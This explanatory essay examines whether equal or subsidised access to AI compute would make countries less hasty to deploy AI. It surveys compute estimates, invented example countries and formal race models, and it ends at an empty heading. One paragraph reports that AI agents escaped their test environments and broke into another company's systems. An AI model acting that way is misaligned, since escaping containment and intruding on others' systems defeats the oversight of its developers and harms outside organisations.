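# Does Equal Access to AI Compute Make Countries Less Hasty to Deploy AI?

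## AI compute, who has it, and what a deployment race is

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. It consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres, along with the electricity, cooling and networking they need. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure it runs on.

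Some writers on AI policy consider unequal access to compute dangerous as well as unfair. A country that fears falling behind may deploy AI before it understands the risks, and subsidised access to compute might ease that fear. Others expect such access to create new competitors or a new dependence on foreign suppliers. Judging between these views requires knowing what compute does, how unevenly countries hold it, and what it means for a country to deploy AI hastily.

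### Training and inference

An AI chip does many simple calculations at once. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Because chips differ in power, analysts count them in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip from the American designer Nvidia. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity is 17.1 million H100-equivalents and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

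Developers divide their chips between research, training and inference, the three uses that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* tries to estimate. Training builds a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. The developer feeds in text, images or other data, measures how far the output is from what it should be, and adjusts the parameters slightly, over and over. Training the strongest models can occupy tens of thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to do work. The parameters stay fixed, and the chips are free for the next user moments after they compute an answer.

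Training a large model can take far more compute than running it for a whole country. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations for each token of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one), and inference takes about 2N for each token the model reads or writes. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose also that each person in a country of ten million puts 10,000 tokens a day through that model, or roughly 7,500 English words. The country would use about 4 × 10²² operations a day, and would take just over four years to use as many as the training run did. A developer who wants the model ready in 100 days therefore needs fifteen times the country's daily capacity, and within a few months it will want to train another. The true ratio would differ,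 because inference tends to use chips less efficiently than training does, and the developer also needs compute for research experiments.

A country that only wants to use AI can manage with much less compute than one that wants to build at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers that make them. Training a frontier model costs a small country as much as a large one, whereas the cost of inference grows with use. A country that only uses AI can pay a foreign developer by the token or rent chips by the hour, without owning any. Where a developer has published a model's parameters, the country can also download them and run the model on a modest cluster at home. In *The Compute Hierarchy* (2026), Gökhan Ereli judges that even states at the bottom of the compute hierarchy can afford useful inference clusters on their public budgets, but that none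 of them can afford frontier training alone.

The saving in compute depends on moderate use, though. If AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) processed a million tokens a day for each of those ten million people, the country would need nearly seven times the daily capacity of the training run. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that this matters for national power, because even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the country with nine times the compute could run roughly nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. So a country can put AI into clinics and tax offices with a little compute, but it needs a great deal to put AI to work everywhere.

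### Who holds the compute

No government publishes a full inventory of its AI chips. The available estimates count different things, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows what was counted.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes the newest estimate, from October 2026, which draws on customs records and data about China's own chip production. By that estimate, 72% of the AI compute that chipmakers have supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. The method works because Taiwanese plants package almost all advanced AI chips, so one set of export records covers most of the trade. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about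 18% by number but 10% by computing power, because China relies more heavily on weaker chips.

Some estimates divide AI compute by where the machines are located. As of May 2025, Epoch AI placed about three-quarters of the performance of known AI clusters (groups of chips that work together as one computer) in the United States and 15% in China. These widely cited figures deserve some caution. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the 2025 paper behind the dataset, estimates that the data cover 10–20% of world capacity, though its authors believe the distribution between countries is broadly right. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because outsiders can see little of China's computing infrastructure.

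Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. All five are American companies, but some of their chips are in other countries. A chip's owner is also not always its user, because most frontier developers rent the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China |
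|---|---|---|---|
| Destination of AI chips, by computing power (Epoch AI) | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Destination of new AI chips, by computing power (何) | first half of 2026 | 78% | no separate figure |
| Location of known clusters (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Ownership by five American companies (Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | 71% | not applicable |

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China according to the chip-supply count, which is the most recent estimate and probably the broadest. Parrack's figure is nine times, Dan Wang's is roughly seven (*America and China*, Freedom Frequency, November 2026), and the older location figures imply five. Some of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be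 about a third of all the compute in the country. That implies a Chinese total of around 2 million, or about 12% of Stanford HAI's world figure, which is reasonably consistent with the customs count.

Other countries have far less AI compute than the top two. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. All of Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. Frontier training is even more concentrated. In Dror Poleg's chart of data from Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account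 for nearly all of the estimated training compute.

What does a share of this kind give a government? Less than it may seem. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the positions a country holds through firms with headquarters there from those it holds because the work takes place on its soil. Swiss firms occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam's firms occupy one and its territory hosts four. Neither kind of link, they note, establishes that the government controls anything. The same caution applies to compute. Access is the use of capacity that someone else controls, ownership is control of the capacity itself, and a data centre inside the border may provide neither if its foreign owner has let all of it to customers elsewhere. (How much control a state needs is the question of sovereignty, which has its own literature.)

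### The investment gap

Money explains a good part of how compute is distributed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put 2026 spending on compute clusters by America's largest technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives $650 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone.

India's national AI compute mission has a budget of $1.25 billion, according to Ereli, which the four companies spend in about seventeen hours at the rate Brookings gives. If India spent it all on chips at an assumed $30,000 each, and paid nothing for buildings or electricity, it could buy about 42,000. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running an estimated 100,000 chips of a recent Nvidia design by December 2025. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, but that sum is for the whole programme and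 is roughly a thirtieth of what the four American companies plan to spend in one year.

China's companies fall somewhere in between. Brookings reports that Alibaba, one of the largest, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

A public programme pays for capacity that a government wants and the market has not supplied, while the American companies build capacity to sell. Many of their customers live in countries with hardly any compute, so part of that $650 billion will serve Indian and European users. Countries therefore differ more in what they spend on AI capacity than in what their citizens can use.

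Turning money into compute also takes time. AI chip production began to limit the buildout in 2026, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Electricity can cause as much delay as chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that starting up a year late would cost an American site about $543 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. In June 2025, when the first chips arrived in Abilene, the European Commission received seventy-six expressions of interest in its gigafactories, but a year later nobody had started building one.

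The capability gap, which is how far one country's AI trails another's, is much smaller than the gap in spending or in chips. Wang puts the best American laboratories six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A country can evidently stay within a year of the frontier with about a seventh of the leader's compute, at least if it has China's engineers and companies. It is doubtful that it can also deploy as much AI as the leader, for the reason Parrack gives.

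### Deployment, haste and races

Deployment means putting an AI system to use in an economy, a government or an army. A ministry deploys a model when it lets the model sort asylum applications, as does a bank that lets one approve loans. Development is the earlier stage, which ends with a model that works in the laboratory. Either can slow down while the other continues. For example, "pacing the frontier", the policy that Parrack examines, would hold frontier research below its maximum speed but let deployment continue.

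Deployment is hasty when the user skips checks that it would have carried out if it had not feared a rival. Suppose a health service plans to test a diagnostic model for six months before doctors rely on it. The deployment is hasty if the service cuts the trial to four weeks because a neighbouring country has announced a similar system and the minister worries about appearing behind. If the service had instead hired more testers and finished the full trial in four weeks, the deployment would have been fast but not hasty. If nobody there had thought to plan a trial, the deployment would have been careless, but access to compute could hardly fix that, because fear of a rival did not cause it.

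This definition is hard to apply because no one can observe what the user would have done without the rival. The evidence can only be indirect, such as a test plan that was shortened after a competitor's announcement, or an agency that checks AI less thoroughly than other equipment of similar risk. Still, the definition covers the behaviour that the argument for sharing compute is about. A looser definition that counted any early deployment as haste would treat the eager adoption of a safe and useful tool as a danger.

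Missed checks can have serious consequences. Parrack recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. In September it cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns, although its competitors were still releasing theirs. So rivalry does not always make companies hasty, even when their income depends on releasing early.

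A deployment race is a situation in which each country deploys sooner because it expects others to gain by deploying first. Two countries that adopt AI in the same year because both find it useful are not racing. Nor are they racing if only one hurries out of fear of the other, although that country may well be hasty. A race need not involve haste, since countries can deploy earlier by spending more to finish testing sooner. But checks take time, and they are an obvious thing to cut when a government believes that a few weeks matter.

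A deployment race is a competition to put existing models to use, and a country can enter it with a model that someone else built. The race that dominates the news is the one to build the strongest model, in which frontier developers and the states behind them need enormous amounts of training compute. Some policy documents distinguish the two races. Anthropic, in two scenarios for US–China competition in 2028, lists a lead in model intelligence separately from leads in adoption and in global distribution. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers who, short of chips and steered by Beijing, compete on things other than raw model strength. The two races are still connected, because each new frontier model gives users something more to deploy, and a developer that launches its model early to beat a competitor is taking part in both.

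A government decides whether and when its army and agencies deploy AI. Companies decide for most of the economy, within the rules the government sets, and a few of those companies own more compute than any state outside the top two. "A country deploys AI hastily" is therefore shorthand for saying that its government either deploys hastily itself or relaxes or delays rules that would have made others wait.

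### Three invented countries

The definitions are easier to test on cases simple enough to hold in the head. Imagine three countries, whose numbers resemble the real ones.

Ardia is the leader, with several frontier developers and about three-quarters of the world's compute. Brenland is a close laggard, with a tenth of the compute and developers whose best models come out about eight months after Ardia's. Cormark has no frontier developer and well under 1% of the world's compute. It rents most of the compute it uses from Ardian companies and could perhaps raise a billion dollars for a public programme.

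Ardia and Brenland are in a race to build AI. Ardia's eight-month lead is short enough for its developers to worry about losing it and for Brenland's to hope to close it. The two countries can also be in a deployment race. If each country's army expects the other to gain an advantage by giving AI control over its air defences, both have a reason to do so first, and both may shorten their trials. Brenland can field models nearly as good as Ardia's but can run far fewer copies, so it might deploy early to compensate, or it might decide that deploying a small force early gains it little.

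Cormark cannot race to build frontier models. A billion dollars would not pay for a frontier training run and the research behind it, and even if it did, Cormark would have to find the money again within the year. It can still be in a deployment race, most plausibly with countries like itself. Suppose that Cormark and a neighbour both depend on back-office work for foreign firms, and each believes that whichever automates first will take the other's contracts. Each then has a reason to let AI handle customers' medical and financial records before anyone has tested how well it does so. Both countries could do this with rented chips and a downloaded model.

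Cormark's relation with Ardia is one-sided. Cormark's ministers may fear that Ardian firms will ruin Cormark's industries, and may drop checks to keep up. Ardia's ministers do not consider Cormark when they set their own deployment dates. By the definition, the two countries are not in a race, yet Cormark's deployment is hasty. A policy meant to reduce haste has to address this case too, and it may well be the most common one, since many countries resemble Cormark and few resemble Brenland.

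Would Brenland or Cormark deploy AI less hastily than it does now if it could use compute on the same terms as Ardia?

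## The argument that access to compute makes countries less hasty

People who expect subsidised compute to make countries like Brenland and Cormark more careful rely on four premises:

1. Countries that are behind in AI deploy it hastily because they are behind.
2. Subsidised access to compute narrows the gap or makes being behind less costly.
3. A country in that position becomes more patient, and does not simply race with better means.
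4. The access is secure enough that the fear does not return.

The argument needs all four premises. Someone who was 80% sure of each one, given the ones before it, would be only 41% sure of the conclusion.

Governments may have other good reasons to share compute, which would hold even if sharing did not reduce haste. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines why and how countries might share AI resources, AI systems or the profits from them. The motives it lists include economic growth in poorer countries and technological self-determination.

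### Where the argument could fail

Fear of a rival is a plausible cause of haste. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats a comparison by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". By similar reasoning, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. This is a conjecture about officials. The paper's example from present politics is the Trump administration, which has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. That example fits the argument badly because the United States has by far the most compute. A country can evidently fear falling behind while it leads, and giving its rivals more compute would hardly reduce that fear.

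The first premise would be false if laggards mostly skipped checks for reasons unrelated to any rival, such as a shortage of testers or an approaching election. It would also be false if they mostly deployed late enough to learn from the leader's mistakes.

Access to compute does not ease a country's fear of being behind if it is behind because it lacks something else. Dennis and colleagues point out that compute, data and skilled staff are of limited use without one another, and that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. A subsidy also does little to ease a country's fears if it provides too little compute to matter, or only pays for compute the country would soon have bought anyway. At the start of 2025, sending a million tokens to a leading model and receiving a million back cost about $18. That was 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia, but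 prices were falling fast and anyone could download models close to the frontier for free.

The premise that access to compute makes countries more patient is false if lack of means was what held a country back. A government that could not afford to put AI in charge of its air defences last year may be able to do so this year with subsidised chips, and be no less afraid of its neighbour. Patience also won't last if the provider can withdraw access at will. If access is withdrawn, a country that had planned on receiving it could be more vulnerable than if nobody had offered it.

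### What countries can share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that a leading country or its companies could share. One is development resources, which include compute, data, training methods and skilled people. States could pool compute, much as European countries pooled resources for particle physics at CERN, or they could pay part of a developer's cloud bill.

Countries can also share the use of finished systems. A $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT costs at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries, so its developer could charge less there, or a government could pay the difference. Countries can share AI's financial proceeds too. Companies could pledge profits above some threshold, or governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid. But the record of foreign aid is discouraging, as only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations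 spending target in 2023.

Compute is partly a development resource and partly a means of using finished systems, because the same chips can train a rival model or run an existing one. What a country can do with compute depends on the terms of access. A cloud provider could classify its customers' work and refuse large training runs, whereas a country that owns its chips can use them as it likes.

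Sharing compute could make a country more patient in three ways. It could narrow the capability gap, make losing the race less harmful, or be offered in exchange for a promise to hold back. Kinds of sharing differ a good deal in how well they do each of these.

| What the country receives | Narrower capability gap | Lower cost of losing | Payment for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Yes, if the amount is large | Partly, through what the country builds or runs | Suitable if the provider can stop the supply |
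| Use of finished systems | Hardly, since the leader stays ahead | Yes, for the civilian economy | Suitable, since access is easy to stop |
| Financial proceeds | Only if the country spends them on AI | Yes, for lost income | Suitable until the provider has paid |

Subsidised compute is thus the most direct way to narrow the gap, but other kinds of help could make losing bearable more directly. Money could help a country that worries about poverty, and access to the leader's models could help one that worries about idle factories, so neither country needs the means to train its own.

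### The cost of losing

Dennis and colleagues argue that countries have less reason to race if those that come second still do reasonably well. Leading states could promise the others useful technology and part of the profits. A country that believed the promise might gain more by investing less in its own AI and taking its share than by entering a risky, winner-take-all race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work with a small model of two states. Each state chooses either to race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all mental work) or to pause for safety. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if there is a catastrophe, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing one.

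Suppose that Ardia pauses and Brenland has to decide whether to do the same. With one plausible setting for Ardia's lead, the model gives Brenland a 27% chance of winning if it pauses too and 62% if it races. Its expected payoffs are then:

- pause: 0.27 + 0.73 × (1 − W)
- race: 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C) + 0.38 × (1 − W)

Brenland needs to be much less worried about catastrophe to pause when the loser gets more. If the loser gets nothing (W = 1), Brenland pauses only if C is at least about 2.8, meaning it considers a catastrophe at least 2.8 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the loser gets half as much as the winner (W = 0.5), a C of about 0.9 is enough.

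If Ardia is already racing, Brenland must be far more alarmed before it will pause alone. The thresholds rise to 13.4 when the loser gets nothing and 6.2 when it gets half. Giving the loser more still helps, but it is much more likely to keep a pause going than to stop a race. The model is also drastically simplified, with two superpowers choosing only once and only between racing and pausing. Most decisions to deploy AI have more options and smaller consequences.

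The calculation depends on W, the difference between Brenland's payoffs from winning and losing. If Brenland receives compute whether it wins or loses, and both payoffs rise equally, W stays the same. Brenland then becomes only slightly more patient, because it has more to lose in a catastrophe. In practice, subsidised compute probably helps a loser more than a winner, who would have plenty anyway, so it reduces W. But the subsidy has to continue after the race, when the winner has the least need to keep its promise.

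Whether access makes a country less hasty also depends on what the country fears losing. Cormark's ministers worry about losing contracts for back-office work, and cheap use of Ardia's models might well let Cormark's firms keep those contracts. But cheaper office software will not reassure Brenland's generals, who worry that Ardia's AI will defeat their air defences.

Advocates of using benefit sharing as a tool of American diplomacy draw a similar line, between sharing benefits and sharing power. Sharing benefits, such as money, models at least a generation old, or newer models that the provider can monitor, leaves the balance of power between provider and recipient roughly unchanged. Sharing power changes that balance, for instance by handing over the parameters of the best models or a veto over their use. Benefits might persuade countries to join a coalition for safe AI, or help the United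 States keep a lead long enough for its developers to slow down and work on safety. A rival that had to give up its own frontier programme would probably demand power, because a country far enough ahead could break its other promises without penalty. The line is blurry, and sharing compute could fall on either side of it, depending on whether the recipient gets enough to train frontier models or only enough to run models in places like hospitals.

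Dennis and colleagues warn that some kinds of sharing could intensify a race. Technology that narrows the gap gives the laggard a better chance of winning, so it may enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. Compute therefore changes Brenland's chances of winning as well as its payoff from losing, and race models differ on the effect of better chances.

Giving money carries less of this danger, at least if the recipient does not spend it on chips. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) takes a standard model of an AI race and adds a pledge to give away very large profits, which makes the competition in the model safer. The competitors are firms, and signing the pledge can be in their own interest. The paper leaves the question of how such a pledge would work between countries to later research.

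Governments may also overestimate what they would lose by coming second in a race to AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work, would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage. If they are right, learning this could make a government more patient even if it received no additional compute. But if the winner would gain such an advantage, a country would need much more than subsidised compute to make second place tolerable.

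### How much of a race comes from the prize

The cost-of-losing argument is of little use if rivals hurry mainly for other reasons. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the danger in a race comes from the contest for the prize. Gan models three identical AI laboratories with equal compute. Each decides how much of its compute to use for research into stronger AI models. More research brings the final stage of AI development sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make the AI models safe. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

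The laboratories go faster than they would under a common rule that set one pace for all of them to maximise their joint payoff. They do so partly because arriving earlier makes a laboratory more likely to win the market, and partly because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, since the rest falls on its competitors.

Gan expresses the pressure as a hurdle, which is how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. Under the common rule, the hurdle is 0.25 percentage points, the monthly cost of waiting for profits. For a racing laboratory it is 8.3 points, of which 0.25 come from impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to others, and 7.5 from the contest.

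| Case in Gan's model | Share of compute spent on research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| They race for a smaller prize | 8% | 49% |
| Every laboratory spends 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5% | 75% | 54% |
| One laboratory slows to the common-rule pace | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Arriving first earns no prize | 0.3% | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

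The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. But the contest's share depends on which force is removed first, because each magnifies the other. If the laboratories first start taking into account all the danger they create, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65%.

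These shares depend heavily on how dangerous the race is. Gan takes the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10%. Below about 12%, impatience and disregard for others would be enough to push the laboratories past the assumed speed, so the contest is not needed to explain it. The calculation also assumes how fast the laboratories race and then adjusts the pull of the prize until they choose that speed. It therefore shows what could explain such a race if one happened, not what drives the real laboratories.

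With that caution, the case of the smaller prize quite strongly supports the argument that countries are less hasty when losing is less bad for them. The winner normally ends up with four times as much as each loser. If it ends up with only twice as much, and nothing else changes, research falls from 50% of compute to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

Several proposed measures would leave the reward for speed in place. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Audits might make companies spend more on safety, but in the model, laboratories race faster when conditions are safer. With the safety share raised to 25%, the probability of catastrophe is still 54%, but it falls to 4% if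 a common rule also governs the pace. If only one laboratory decides to slow down, its rivals slow only partly, and the probability stays at 57%.

Equal compute does not stop the laboratories from racing either. All three have the same amount from the beginning, but a month's head start is still worth having. More competitors also raise the probability of catastrophe, from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. A subsidy that made Cormark another contender at the frontier could therefore increase haste, even if it made the world's compute more equal.

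If every laboratory published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. The laboratories would then slow to the pace set by the common rule. Such complete openness is a much stronger kind of equality than equal access to chips, and developers fall short of it in practice because they publish late and keep some findings private.

### From laboratories to countries

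Differences between firms and countries limit what we can learn from this model. The laboratories compete for a market, whereas governments also care about security. Nobody can impose a common rule on rival governments the way a government can on its companies. Countries like Cormark are not competing for the prize at the frontier, so making it smaller may not change their behaviour.

The danger also differs, because a badly tested benefits system in Cormark would mainly harm Cormark's own citizens. Its government therefore has more reason to be careful than a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger. The model also covers the race to develop AI, not the race to deploy it. Its simplest result is the most likely to carry over. Rivals will hurry as long as there is an advantage to arriving first, even if they have equal means and good safety practices.

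A companion paper applies similar reasoning to two countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates what a country gains from surviving, Y, from what it gains from strategic control, Z. Each country can keep to a joint pause or secretly advance. With the paper's illustrative figures for risk and cost, the temptation to advance comes to:

0.35 × Z − 0.1 × Y − 0.6

Gan sets Y at 1 and Z at 4, which makes the temptation 0.7. If shared benefits improve life in both countries whoever is in control, and Y rises to 2, the temptation falls only to 0.6. If control becomes less valuable, and Z falls to 3, the temptation halves to 0.35. A guaranteed share for the country without control has both effects and lowers the temptation to 0.25. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports these particular values of Y and Z. But the comparison suggests that making control less valuable increases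 patience much more than giving both countries benefits that don't depend on who is in control.

Sharing compute can also make the leader less patient. In the same paper, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, the follower needs only 4.4 months. Giving Brenland that much compute would leave Ardia far less time to react if Brenland broke a joint pause, so Ardia might be less willing to begin one.

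### Public compute as a way to compete

Many governments want compute so that they can compete harder in AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) reports that supporters of public compute think countries need it to remain competitive amid "arms race" dynamics. Its survey lists the objectives of six programmes. The United States wants to maintain global leadership in AI, China wants to build its own chips and software in response to American export controls, and France wants digital sovereignty. The European Union, India and the United Kingdom emphasise supercomputing, domestic industry and scientific research. More careful deployment is not a listed objective of any of the six programmes.

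This is evidence against the premise about patience, but it isn't strong. A minister may talk of a race because it helps secure money from the treasury, whatever the machines are for. Academic researchers are still the main users of many public compute programmes, and most of these researchers deploy nothing on a national scale. Governments also run these programmes mostly for their own researchers and companies, and a country might behave differently with compute that a foreign rival had provided to reassure it.

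Still, a government that buys compute to catch up has little reason to attach conditions that would slow its users down. Some programmes set safety requirements, but according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the most common conditions concern open publication and licences. A scheme meant to make countries more patient would need different conditions. For example, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining transfers of technology and money with measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities.

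## How the gap between rivals changes the risks they take

Enough subsidised compute would narrow Ardia's lead over Brenland. Researchers can't experiment with the gap between two real powers, so most research on the effects of narrowing it uses formal models of technology races. In some models, a smaller gap makes the leader cut corners, while in others it gives the laggard a reason to stop doing so.

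### A close rival leaves the leader less room for safety

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

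Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much it loses when a rival succeeds instead. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The laggard then succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

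s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. It therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If subsidised compute cuts the lead to 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%. Halving enmity to 0.5 would bring the risk back to 40%.

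A scheme that halves the gap must therefore also halve enmity to keep the risk the same. This may be possible, since Armstrong and colleagues count sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity. A gift of compute could reduce both, and the risk would fall if enmity shrank by a larger proportion than the gap. But compute narrows the gap as soon as the laggard uses it, whereas governments usually take longer to trust each other.

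Only the leader is hasty in this model. The laggard never launches anything, because the leader cuts just enough corners to make overtaking not worth the risk. We therefore learn something about how Ardia might react to a stronger Brenland, but little about whether Brenland would become more patient. We also can't use the model to estimate the size of an effect, only its direction, because we don't know how to convert an eight-month lead into units of safety.

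### More competitors and better information

Subsidised compute may also bring new teams into the race. To study their effect, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that capability matters more than cutting corners. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
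|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by lowering its safety, and the best two teams are more likely to be close together. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then lower their safety, and a weak team seldom beats many others. In this case, with enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

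In newer models, too, more competitors mostly mean more danger. In Gan's model, total risk can rise when more laboratories join, even if each one responds by slowing its own research. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. This is a reason not to divide the world's existing compute among more contenders. Adding compute so that each firm has more could raise or lower the risk.

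The table also shows that it can be dangerous for teams to know how close the race is. A team that knows it is barely ahead has a good reason to cut corners, but without knowing where it stands, it cannot tell whether doing so would change the result.

### Why a frustrated laggard cuts corners

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks, which is very close to hasty deployment. Here, the laggard can be the one that deploys hastily.

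Whether closing the gap raises or lowers the shared risk depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the laggard is. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Closing the gap then adds a country that is willing to deploy, which raises the shared risk. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, the laggard cuts corners while it is still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

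A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. A disaster counts as a loss of 1, a rival's victory as a loss equal to enmity, and a win as no loss. In this example, Brenland will certainly lose if it waits, because Ardia will master AI-controlled air defences first. If Brenland deploys a system it does not yet understand, it runs a 10% risk of disaster. Deploying also gives it a 30% chance of winning if it is close behind Ardia, but only a 5% chance if it is far behind. If Brenland neither wins nor causes a disaster, Ardia wins.

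| Brenland's position | Enmity | Expected loss if it deploys now | Expected loss if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Close behind | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Far behind | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.50 |

Brenland risks a disaster only when it would hate to lose and has a decent chance of winning. If it felt less enmity toward its rival, winning would not be worth the risk, and if it were far behind, its chance of winning would be too small to justify it.

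Suppose Brenland catches up. It understands the technology better, so it can deploy an equally capable system with a 1% risk of disaster instead of 10%. It can also spend more time on tests without expecting to lose. This is a clear improvement if Brenland was already taking the 10% risk. But a less hostile Brenland that deployed nothing while it was behind may find a 1% risk acceptable, and Ardia may then deploy sooner as well.

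By this reasoning, a gap is most dangerous when it is small enough to give a hostile laggard hope of winning but too large for it to win by careful work. A subsidy that moved Brenland from far behind to close behind would make it hastier and could be worse than no subsidy, while one that brought it level would make it more careful.

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the laggard catches up by learning, which makes its technology both more powerful and safer to use. Compute might not do both. If Brenland's engineers used it to test their systems more thoroughly, they would learn how to use them safely. But if the army used it to run a larger system that nobody had tested, Brenland would gain power without the understanding that made it careful in the example.

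Sharing safety methods along with the compute would help less than expected. Stafford and colleagues find that when rivals are holding back their riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can lead the rivals to deploy them. This can cancel part of the benefit of the safety work or even increase the danger.

### What people do when they fall behind

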